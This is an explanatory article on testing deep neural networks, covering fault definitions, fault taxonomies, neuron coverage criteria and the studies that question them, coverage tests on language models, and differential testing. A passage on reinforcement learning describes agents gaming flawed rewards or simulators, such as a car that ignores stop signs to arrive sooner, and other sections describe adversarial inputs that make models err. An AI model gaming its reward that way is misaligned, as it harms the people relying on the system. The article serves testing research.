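# Testing deep neural networks for faults, and why reinforcement learning systems are harder to test

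## What is being tested, and what counts as a fault?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on thousands, or nowadays billions, of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers write a training procedure to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. The procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs serve some goal. Testing a network means looking for cases where it doesn't behave as people require, then finding out why.

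*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) covers 144 papers on testing learned systems. About 120 of them dealt with supervised learning, which trains a system on correct answers, and only one dealt with reinforcement learning, which trains a system using a score. Interest in testing reinforcement learning has grown since then, and *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) covers 49 studies, more than half of them from 2023 and 2024.

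### A digit classifier and a parking agent

A supervised model learns from inputs that come with correct answers, or labels. Take a classifier of handwritten digits. MNIST, a public collection of digit images, supplies 60,000 labelled images for training and another 10,000 for testing. The training program feeds a batch of images through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs stray from the labels), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It goes through the whole collection many times. After that the weights stay fixed, and the developers measure accuracy on the test images. If h is the model, xᵢ one of m test images and yᵢ its label, then

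accuracy = (1/m) · Σᵢ I[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where I is 1 when the prediction matches the label and 0 when it does not. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, trained a small network called LeNet-5 this way and reached 87.85 per cent, which leaves 1,215 of the 10,000 test images wrong. That is a poor score for MNIST, and it makes the network a convenient specimen.

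An agent is a network that chooses an action at each step in an environment, and nobody supplies the correct action. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trained one to park a car. The environment is a simulated car park with 20 spots, of which some are occupied and one is the target. At each step the agent receives an observation (numbers that describe the car's situation) and outputs an action, here a throttle value and a steering value. The simulator then moves the car to its next state and returns a reward. The reward consists of a penalty proportional to the car's distance from the target, a bonus for reaching the target, and a large extra penalty for hitting a parked vehicle. An episode, which is one run from start to finish, ends when the car stands in the right spot at the right angle, hits a parked vehicle, or runs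 out of time.

The return is the total reward over an episode. Training searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, and here it is a network. The training program runs thousands of episodes from varied starting positions, includes some untried actions in case they bring higher returns, and adjusts the weights to make actions with high returns more likely.

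The standard mathematical form of such a problem is a Markov decision process. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states: every position, heading and speed of the car in every layout of the car park.
- A is the set of actions, here pairs of throttle and steering values.
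- T is the transition function. T(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function, which gives the immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A policy π assigns an action to each state, and the discounted return of an episode is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on to the last step. With γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away is discounted to about 36 per cent of its original value. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This definition refers to the full state, but in practice an observation often omits part of it.

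A tester can vary the start of the episode. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) lists 24 elements in an environment configuration for the parking agent: the target spot, the car's heading, its x and y position, and the 20 parking spots. Biagiola and Tonella admit only valid configurations. For instance, the target must be empty, and the car may not start so close to a parked vehicle that no manoeuvre is possible. If every valid configuration has a solution, an impossible task cannot be the cause of a crash.

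### Faults and failures

A failure is wrong behaviour observed in a test, such as a classifier reading a 4 as a 9 or a car clipping the one beside it. A fault is a defect that can cause such behaviour. In ordinary software, a wrong output usually means that some line of code is wrong, so programmers infer a fault from a failure without much thought.

In a neural network, a wrong output is less certain evidence of a fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats a misclassification as a failure that need not point to a bug, since no network can guarantee to classify everything correctly. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, argue that errors are tolerable as long as their share stays within a given statistical limit. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a misprediction implies a fault. The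 disagreement seems smaller than it sounds. A developer learns almost nothing from one smudged digit that the model gets wrong. But if the model misreads forty sevens that all have a bar through the stem, the errors probably have a common cause that the developer can address.

The cause of a fault can be in the training code, the data or the settings. A coding mistake may be as small as putting array dimensions in the wrong order; one developer described a program that loaded its data that way and still ran without reporting an error. In the data, the cause may be a misleading pattern. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) created one deliberately by labelling pictures of castles and palaces "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. A bad setting can do as much harm as bad code. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight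 adjustment, is the setting usually suspected, and another developer saw accuracy move by up to 10 or 15 per cent when the rate changed by one or two orders of magnitude.

The learned weights can also contain faults, separately from the training data. A network trained on the mislabelled castle pictures keeps the fault in its weights until someone retrains it, even if the labels have been corrected. With reinforcement learning agents, the reward and the simulator can be faulty too. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that earns more reward by ignoring stop signs, because its reward depends on arrival time. If a simulator failed to register light contact between cars, an agent could learn to scrape past other cars and still pass every simulated test.

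Researchers have used the word "fault" for nearly all of this, which makes their fault counts less meaningful. Aghababaeyan and colleagues group misclassified images by visual features, true label and predicted label, and count each group as one fault. They sort the digit classifier's 1,215 misclassified images into 85 faults, leaving out 58 images that fit no group. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) use the same method and report 319 faults for a classifier of small colour photographs and 5,801 for one that covers the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a much larger collection. They have a good reason to group failures, since two sets of tests can expose the same number of failures but very different numbers of causes. But the number of groups also depends on the clustering program's settings, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose using two quality scores and a manual check.

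Zolfagharian and colleagues, by contrast, treat a fault as a problem in an agent's policy. They distinguish "functional" faults (a broken requirement) from "reward" faults (too low a return), and they search for and count episodes with a functional fault. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) covers errors in the code and configuration of training programs, and its 5,542 cases are records of training runs in which researchers planted such errors. Comparing 85, 5,801 and 5,542 therefore can't show which kind of system is buggier. Sunba and colleagues list definitions of failure specific to reinforcement learning among the four main challenges of their field.

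### The faults developers report

The usual reference for faults made by people is *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 1,059 items from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and from projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the three most popular deep learning frameworks at the time. The items were 477 discussions, 271 issue reports and proposed changes, and 311 committed code changes. At least two people labelled each item with the root cause of the problem. Only 149 items described a fault specific to deep learning.

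Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners then added 226 more instances. The final taxonomy holds 375 instances of 92 types, under five headings:

- Model: the wrong kind of network, too many or too few layers, an unsuitable activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output).
- Tensors and inputs: arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format.
- Training, the largest category: scarce or mislabelled data, missing preprocessing, badly chosen settings, the wrong loss function.
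- GPU usage: mistakes in handling the graphics processors that do the arithmetic.
- API: misuse of the framework's own functions.

Of the taxonomy's 92 fault types, 27 came only from the interviews. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the online material, while wrong tensor shapes came up five times in the interviews and 21 times online. People post questions about error messages but rarely about having too little data. To check the taxonomy, 21 other developers were surveyed. At least half of them had encountered faults in each of 13 of the 15 categories on the form. Problems with training data were the most common, encountered by 95 per cent.

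Twenty interviews and 21 survey answers are a small sample, and the counts measure which faults people report, which may not be the ones that do the most damage. None of the taxonomy's five headings is devoted to rewards or simulators, and researchers later built separate taxonomies for reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) still uses the original scheme to sort its faults.

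The "real" faults in benchmarks used to evaluate testing tools may not closely match the faults developers reported. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, define a deep learning fault narrowly, as inadequate behaviour whose root cause is a human error in development or training. They examined 490 faults from five benchmarks and found 305 suitable for study. They then checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 faults, or 15.4 per cent, passed every check. After relaxing the data conditions for faults in tensor shapes, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. A tool's success rate on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds the bugs that developers face.

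### Testing without a specification

In ordinary software testing, a test case is an input and the conditions for running it, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. A test oracle determines whether the result is right. For the digit classifier, a test case is an image, and the oracle is a label from a person. For the parking agent, a test case is an environment configuration, and running it takes a whole episode. The oracle can be a simple rule that the agent fails if the car hits something or does not park in time.

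A payroll program has a specification that states what it must compute, and testers derive the oracle from it. The digit classifier has no specification because nobody has managed to write down which arrangements of pixels make a 7, which is why a network is trained to recognise them. The problem is older than deep learning, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to Elaine Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" programs. In practice, people label the inputs one at a time, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lists the cost of that labour among the main obstacles to testing.

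Ordinary code also has a visible structure. If a payroll program treats incomes above some threshold differently, its code has a branch for that, and a tester can check that the test suite exercises both sides. The classifier has no branch for "this is a 3". Its layers apply the same kinds of arithmetic to every image, and the information that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 is spread across the weights.

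Testers of ordinary code also assume that inputs which exercise the same part of the program succeed or fail together, so one test can stand for many. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that adversarial examples break this assumption. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the model get it wrong. The model h classifies the original input x correctly, the altered input x′ lies within a small distance δ of x, and h(x′) ≠ h(x). If the inputs are images, the two may look identical to a person.

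Repair also differs. Ghamizi and colleagues note that developers fix a learned model by retraining it on additional data, whereas they fix ordinary software by editing its code.

The choice of testing method depends on what the tester can access. White-box testing requires access to the network's internals and its training data. Black-box testing requires neither. The tester supplies inputs and, in most methods, observes outputs. Zolfagharian and colleagues add data-box testing, which requires only the training data. For an agent, that data is the log of its training episodes. A customer who buys a proprietary model is often limited to black-box methods.

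### What an average hides

Accuracy gives every test image the same weight. Suppose the classifier misreads every seven with a bar through its stem, and ten of the 10,000 test images are such sevens. The fault lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, and a slight improvement on another digit would hide it. In a country where most people write their sevens with a bar, the same model would misread most postcodes that contain a seven.

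Rare failures of an agent are easy to miss. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, took configurations from a parking agent's training log, re-ran them with the finished agent, and found that it failed in 1.4 per cent. At that rate, a developer who tries 100 configurations has a chance of 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about one in four, of seeing no failures. Biagiola and Tonella warn that seeing no failures can lead developers to overrate an agent and release an unsafe one. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs to try about 213 configurations. If the agent fails in only one of every 10,000 configurations, the developer needs to try roughly 30,000, which takes more than ten days of computing at half a minute of simulation each.

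## What does neuron coverage measure, and does raising it reveal more faults?

Programmers can't run a program on every possible input, so they measure how much of the code their tests have run. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's statements that the tests run at least once. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because a test can run a faulty line and still get the right answer.

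Coverage criteria for neural networks apply this idea to neurons, the units that make up a layer. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Researchers hoped that tests that activated more neurons would reveal more faults.

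### Why count neurons?

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* because code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks. A network's code is a short program for layer-by-layer arithmetic, and almost any input runs all of it. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, three for each of five tasks such as reading digits, classifying photographs and steering a car. The inputs executed 100 per cent of the Python code for every network, but their neuron coverage never exceeded 34 per cent.

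Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test suite T:

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of all neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. (The formula printed in 2017 has "for all x" instead of "for some x", but the accompanying text describes the version above, which later papers use.)

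Pei and colleagues rescaled the outputs within each layer to run from 0 to 1 and set t at 0.75. Ten inputs covered 25.7 to 33.1 per cent of the neurons in the three MNIST digit classifiers, but only 0.3 to 1.5 per cent in the much larger ImageNet classifiers. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7 to 83.6 per cent of the neurons in the same three digit classifiers.

This comparison rules out code coverage, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is any better at exposing faults. Pei and colleagues offered two further experiments in its favour. In one, they took a network of 268 neurons and counted how many neurons were activated by both images in a pair of digit images. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 of these, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. The active neurons therefore depend on what the image shows,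 so a test suite with only one kind of image will leave many neurons inactive.

The other experiment ran their input generator, which alters images until similar networks disagree about them, with and without a term that rewards activating inactive neurons. The term raised neuron coverage by only one or two percentage points, but the altered images ended up further from the originals. In one run, the average summed difference in pixel values rose from 237.9 to 283.3, while the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because they thought the generator was finding more diverse failures instead of repeating one. But they measured diversity as the distance between each altered image and its own original, so all 776 images could lie far from their originals and still fail for the same reason.

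### The other criteria, with a worked example

Take a layer of four neurons and three test inputs that produce these outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Input B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Input C | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the tests cover neurons 1 and 3, so neuron coverage is 50 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises coverage to 75 per cent with the same network and tests, because input C then also covers neuron 2. A low threshold can make the criterion almost useless. *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), notes that a few inputs from the training data can achieve full neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100 per cent coverage, and reports that unusual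 inputs can still cause problems after coverage is complete.

In 2018 Lei Ma and colleagues proposed a finer set of criteria under the name DeepGauge. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) give the formulas in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. *k-multisection neuron coverage* (KMNC) starts from the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, lowₙ and upₙ. It divides that range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

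KMNC = Σₙ (number of sections of neuron n reached) / (k · |N|)

Suppose every neuron in the example has a range from 0 to 1, and k is 4. The outputs of neurons 1 and 2 fall in two sections each, those of neuron 3 in three, and those of neuron 4 in one. That covers 8 of the 16 sections, or 50 per cent.

*Neuron boundary coverage* (NBC) looks outside the training range. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above upₙ, and L the set that some test pushes below lowₙ, then

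NBC = (|U| + |L|) / (2 · |N|)

*Strong neuron activation coverage* (SNAC) uses only the upper end, so SNAC = |U| / |N|. NBC and SNAC are both zero in the example, because no output leaves the range from 0 to 1. If neuron 2 had never exceeded 0.25 in training, its output of 0.3 on input C would make NBC 1/8 and SNAC 1/4.

*Top-k neuron coverage* (TKNC) is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test:

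TKNC = |⋃ₓ ⋃ₗ topₖ(x, l)| / |N|

where topₖ(x, l) is the set of the k most active neurons in layer l on input x. With k = 1, the example scores 25 per cent, since neuron 1 comes first on every input. With k = 2, it scores 75 per cent: neurons 1 and 3 lead on inputs A and C, and neurons 1 and 2 on input B. A related criterion, *top-k neuron patterns*, counts the different combinations of leading neurons, of which there are two here.

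Sun and colleagues started from a stricter rule for ordinary software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and aviation guidance applies to the most critical programs. Suppose a program takes a branch if (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. The tester must show that each of the three conditions can change the decision by itself. For example, with b fixed at 1 and c at 0, lowering a from 5 to 2 changes the decision from true to false. Four well-chosen tests can show this for all three conditions.

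In the version for networks, the condition is a neuron in one layer and the decision is a neuron in the next. *Sign-sign coverage* is the share of such pairs that the tests cover. Two inputs cover a pair if the condition neuron is the only one in its layer whose weighted sum changes sign between them, and the decision neuron's sum changes sign too. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a layer of three neurons has sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input and −1, 2 and −1 for another. Only the first neuron changes sign, because zero counts as positive. The sum of the first neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs cover that pair.

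A neuron can also change sign when no neuron in the layer before it does. *Value-sign coverage* handles this case by requiring a large enough change of value in the first neuron, and the developer decides how large. The remaining two criteria require a large change of value, rather than of sign, in the second neuron. Measuring these criteria takes a lot of computation because the tester has to compare tests in pairs, and a suite of 10,000 tests contains almost 50 million pairs.

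*Surprise coverage*, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, compares tests with the training data. The surprise of an input is a number that grows as its pattern of activations departs from the patterns that the training data produced. One way to measure it is by the distance between the patterns. The tester sets a lower and an upper limit for surprise, divides the interval into n buckets, and computes

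SC = (number of buckets that contain at least one test) / n

With ten buckets between limits of 0 and 10, tests with surprise 1.2, 1.7 and 6.3 cover two of them, or 20 per cent. A high score requires both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Do higher scores go with fewer faults?

All these formulas measure which activations the tests produce. None of them uses the correct answers, so whether coverage is related to faults has to be tested empirically.

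Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared coverage with robustness, which is how hard it is to fool a model with adversarial examples. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each, which made 100 models in all. For every model they computed eight coverage measures on the standard test images, along with two kinds of robustness score. The first, CLEVER, estimates how large a change to an input must be before the label can change, and the second, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

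They compared the scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks whether two measures put each pair of models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders always agree and −1 if they never do. Between neuron coverage and CLEVER, it ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. A value of −0.2 means the measures agree on about 40 per cent of pairs and disagree on 60 per cent, so models with higher coverage were weakly associated with lower robustness. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and a robustness score was a weak one for SNAC on the colour photographs.

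Dong and colleagues also checked whether adversarial examples that raised coverage more led to larger gains in robustness after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-k neuron coverage, where the correlation was negative.

The first of these results is less damaging than it looks. It comes from running the same 10,000 test images on different models, so the correlation partly reflects differences in network design. For example, the images may cover less of one network because it has more neurons. Some correlations changed direction from one family of networks to another. A tester, by contrast, usually has a single model and wants to know which tests to add.

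Yan and colleagues came closer to that situation in 2020 with DeepHunter, a tool that rotates, blurs and otherwise alters images and uses coverage to decide which ones to keep. As they added these images to the training data, coverage rose, but the quality of the retrained models did not rise with it. Yang and colleagues repeated the study with a larger network and satellite images, and got the same result. None of their quality measures improved steadily as coverage increased.

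Yang and colleagues then added a comparison that better isolates the effect of coverage. They took the altered images that a model got wrong, separated those that raised coverage from those that did not, and retrained one series of models on each group. If failures that raise coverage are more valuable, the first series should turn out better. On 11 quality measures they found no significant difference, with p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is really no effect) from 0.079 to 0.487. The study could have missed a small benefit, but a benefit that small would hardly justify the computation needed to measure coverage.

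DeepHunter also found fewer failures (p < 0.001) than methods that follow the network's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the loss. This comparison is rather uneven, because gradient methods search directly for wrong answers. An experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) is more informative. According to Yang and colleagues, adding a term that favours high neuron coverage to a gradient method made it worse at producing adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that pursuing coverage in that study could produce less natural inputs, and that coverage could even correlate negatively with fault detection.

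One finding by Yang and colleagues supports using DeepHunter, though not necessarily using coverage. Retraining on the failures that gradient methods found did not repair the failures that DeepHunter found, and it lowered accuracy on them (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the gradient failures either. The two approaches evidently expose different weaknesses, so a tool that finds fewer failures can still be worth running.

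Statement coverage is useful, to the extent that it is, because a bug is in a particular place in the code, and tests that never run that code will miss it. The analogy with neuron coverage fails because adversarial examples can occur throughout the regions that coverage criteria define, as work cited by Dong and colleagues found. A section of a neuron's range can therefore contain activations from thousands of correct answers and many wrong ones. Once one correctly handled input produces an activation in that section, the section counts as covered, and a tester following the criterion has no reason to test it again. Yang and colleagues point out that even for ordinary code, some studies have found coverage to be a poor indicator of how well a test suite works.

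### A criterion without thresholds, and the objections to it

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted that the existing criteria correlate poorly with test quality. They put this down to the way the criteria treat neurons, one at a time and as either on or off, and saw no reason to give up on coverage. In their view a network works with the joint distribution of the outputs in each layer, so a criterion should describe that distribution. They drew up eight requirements. A criterion should:

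- describe the output of a neuron as a continuous number;
- take correlations between neurons into account;
- describe how the outputs of a layer are distributed;
- allow for density, meaning that outputs are common in some regions and rare in others;
- be able to use knowledge from the training data;
- run as matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors do quickly;
- be cheap to update when new tests arrive;
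- have no settings that someone must choose.

Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses variance and covariance. The variance of a neuron's output measures how widely it spreads across the tests. The covariance of two neurons measures how far their outputs move together:

cov(i, j) = E[(oᵢ − E[oᵢ]) · (oⱼ − E[oⱼ])]

where oᵢ is the output of neuron i and E is the average over the tests. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer l with m neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all m² covariances, and the score of the network is the sum over its layers:

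NLCₗ = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

NLC = Σₗ NLCₗ

For the layer in the worked example, NLCₗ is about 0.008. Unlike 50 per cent, this number has no obvious meaning, because the largest possible value is unknown.

Kim and colleagues object that NLC has no upper limit, whereas a coverage criterion should give developers a target and some idea of when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues had already argued that developers should make the value as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept this as a goal for an automatic generator, but not as guidance for a developer deciding whether to stop.

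They also show that adding tests to a suite can lower its NLC. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, its mean output is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, which lowers the NLC score.

Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this too, and proposed counting a test only if it raises the score. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests are not counted. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, and stops there. Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was 0.84 to 4.22 per cent below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46 to 10.42 per cent below it on ImageNet. Many comparisons between test suites rely on smaller differences than these.

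Adding up absolute covariances discards information as well. Consider the covariance matrices

Σ₁ = [4 1 0; 1 4 1; 0 1 4] and Σ₂ = [4 0 2; 0 4 0; 2 0 4]

where semicolons separate the rows. In Σ₁, neuron 2 varies with both its neighbours. In Σ₂, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is uncorrelated with either. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC is the same. Kim and colleagues suggest the determinant, which measures the volume that the outputs occupy and equals 56 for Σ₁ and 48 for Σ₂. They concede that it would not cure the problems with order and upper limits. The sum over layers has a defect of its own: the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total for every network and dataset they tried. A criterion meant to describe every layer therefore describes mostly one. Their simplest remedy is to report each layer separately.

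Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence that NLC works better than older criteria. For that comparison, Yuan and colleagues needed pairs of test suites in which one was known to be better. They compared 10,000 real test images with 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images, and assumed that a good criterion must score the real images higher because they are more diverse. Kim and colleagues object that diversity depends on how it is measured. They calculated how far the average distribution of activations in sets of noisy copies diverged from that in the full CIFAR-10 test set, with zero meaning identical distributions. The divergence was about 0.00006 when the 100 originals were chosen at random, but 0.0114 when they all came from one cluster of similar images.

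By this measure, which compares average activations, noisy copies of a few well-spread images can look much like the full set. The measure is lenient, though, because two collections can have the same averages while one contains a much wider variety of images. The example shows that the assumed order doesn't always hold, but most people would still call the real images more diverse.

The objection about faults is stronger. Yuan and colleagues also assumed that test suites of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than ordinary test images because they reveal more errors. Kim and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a broad suite that triggers none. A suite made up entirely of strange cases can be very good at causing failures and still leave most normal behaviour untested. Because coverage and fault detection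 are different properties, a coverage criterion should not get credit for scoring a suite higher when it reveals more errors.

Kim and colleagues backed this up with 101 mutants, which are copies of a model with a planted fault. Ordinary CIFAR-10 test images detected 44 of them, and the same kind of images with adversarial changes too small to alter the model's answers detected 46. The difference of two is far too small to show that the altered images are better, but they were clearly not much worse, although Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such changes make a weaker test suite.

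Kim and Yoo are also two of the inventors of surprise coverage, a competing criterion, which is relevant to their argument, but their arithmetic is correct regardless. Kim and colleagues do call one of the NLC experiments properly designed. In it, Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide how they altered test inputs, and reported errors of better quality and greater diversity.

### Language models

Nearly all of this research used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven criteria on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their models, including BERT, T5 and LLaMA-2, are old and small by current standards, with at most 7 billion weights. A transformer processes text in pieces called tokens, so a neuron has a separate output for each token. Ren and colleagues averaged these outputs over the whole text, which reduces computation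 but may hide a neuron's strong reaction to a single word.

Their main experiment separates the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of an unfamiliar input. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two versions of each by changing a few letters or words. Only one of the two versions changed the model's answer. In a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, for example, writing "Htow" for "How" made no difference, while "medicwne" for "medicine" led to a wrong answer. If coverage responds to errors, adding the failing texts to the test suite should raise it more than adding the harmless ones.

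Coverage rises mostly because the added inputs are unusual. Adding failing texts raised the boundary coverage of LLaMA-2 from 0.450 to as much as 0.675, but harmless texts had almost the same effect. For models of LLaMA-2's type, boundary coverage rose by an average of 0.221 with failing texts and 0.216 with harmless ones. Over all criteria and models, failing texts added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than harmless ones (0.28 in one passage of the paper). The difference was statistically significant for some of the criteria, so it probably isn't pure chance, but it is too small to help a tester recognise a suite that reveals errors.

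The NLC results support the warning by Kim and colleagues about falling scores. On LLaMA-2, adding 5,000 failing texts lowered the NLC score from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177, depending on the attack that produced the texts.

Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared real texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a small sample. They expected coverage to be highest for the real texts, lower for a larger set of copies and lowest for a smaller set. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion for classification and, according to their tables, in 18 of 22 for translation and summarising. The design comes from Yuan and colleagues, so the objection that diversity has no single definition applies here too. But in a further test, Ren and colleagues kept the number of texts fixed, and coverage generally rose as they drew the copies from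 larger samples.

They also compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 5,000 texts divided equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. The first increase is unsurprising, because adding tests can't lower coverage under most criteria. The second is more informative because both sets are the same size. For BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 0.675 with one class and 0.830 with two. At a threshold of 0.25 it was 1.000 for both, so it did not distinguish between them.

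Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the search for failing texts. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 altered ones by each of five methods and counted how many changed the model's answer:

| Guidance | Failing texts out of 10,000 | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | about 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage (NBC) | 1,815 | about 115 seconds |
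| Strong activation coverage (SNAC) | 1,801 | about 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | about 265 seconds |

Neuron coverage alone produced 15 more failing texts than random changes did, which is well within the range of chance. All three criteria together raised the share of failing texts from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29 per cent more failures than random changes produced. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 per cent, but the counts support the 4.56 in its abstract. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on what else the tester could do with the time, since the combined guidance took more than two hours for tasks where the model writes text.

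### What is coverage still good for?

Coverage can help a team decide which inputs to label. Measuring it doesn't require correct answers, so a team with a million unlabelled texts and money to label 5,000 can use it to avoid picking 5,000 near-copies. Ren and colleagues recommend this use, and their results on variety and class balance support it. The threshold has to be high enough that scores aren't all near 100 per cent, and NLC is a poor choice because it depends on order.

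Boundary coverage has a narrower use, which is to identify inputs that drive neurons outside the range they had in training. These inputs are worth checking because the training data gives little assurance about them, though most may be harmless. Using several criteria together to guide test generation gave a moderate gain on language models, but the results on images were mostly discouraging.

There is no good evidence for treating high neuron coverage as proof that a network is reliable. A team that reaches 95 per cent coverage cannot conclude that it has found most of the faults, or that its model is more robust than one with 70 per cent. Guo and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing published up to April 2025 and list the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

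Most of these criteria are white-box methods. A black-box alternative is to measure coverage of the inputs. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) trained a separate network to describe each input by a small number of features, and counted the combinations of feature values that the tests included. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, a stronger correlation than the studies above found for neuron coverage.

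## How are failing inputs found without labelling every input?

Coverage doesn't show which of a model's answers are wrong, so the tester still needs an oracle, a way to determine the correct answers. People label digits quickly and reliably, but other inputs are harder to label. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it, and running every suspect file in a protected environment is slow. Automatic test generation adds to the labelling work because a program can alter thousands of images in the time a person needs to label a hundred.

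Testers reduce the labelling by comparing a model's outputs with other outputs instead of with labels, and by choosing carefully which inputs to label.

### Comparing answers with each other

Differential testing runs the same input through several models built for the same task. If two steering models turn left and a third turns right, at least one is probably wrong. Programmers have long tested compilers and PDF viewers this way.

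The method requires at least two models that differ enough to disagree. Pei and colleagues trained variants of a small digit classifier and searched for images on which a variant and the original gave different answers. The search took an average of 257 steps when the two training sets differed by 10,000 images, and 616 steps when they differed by 100. When they differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

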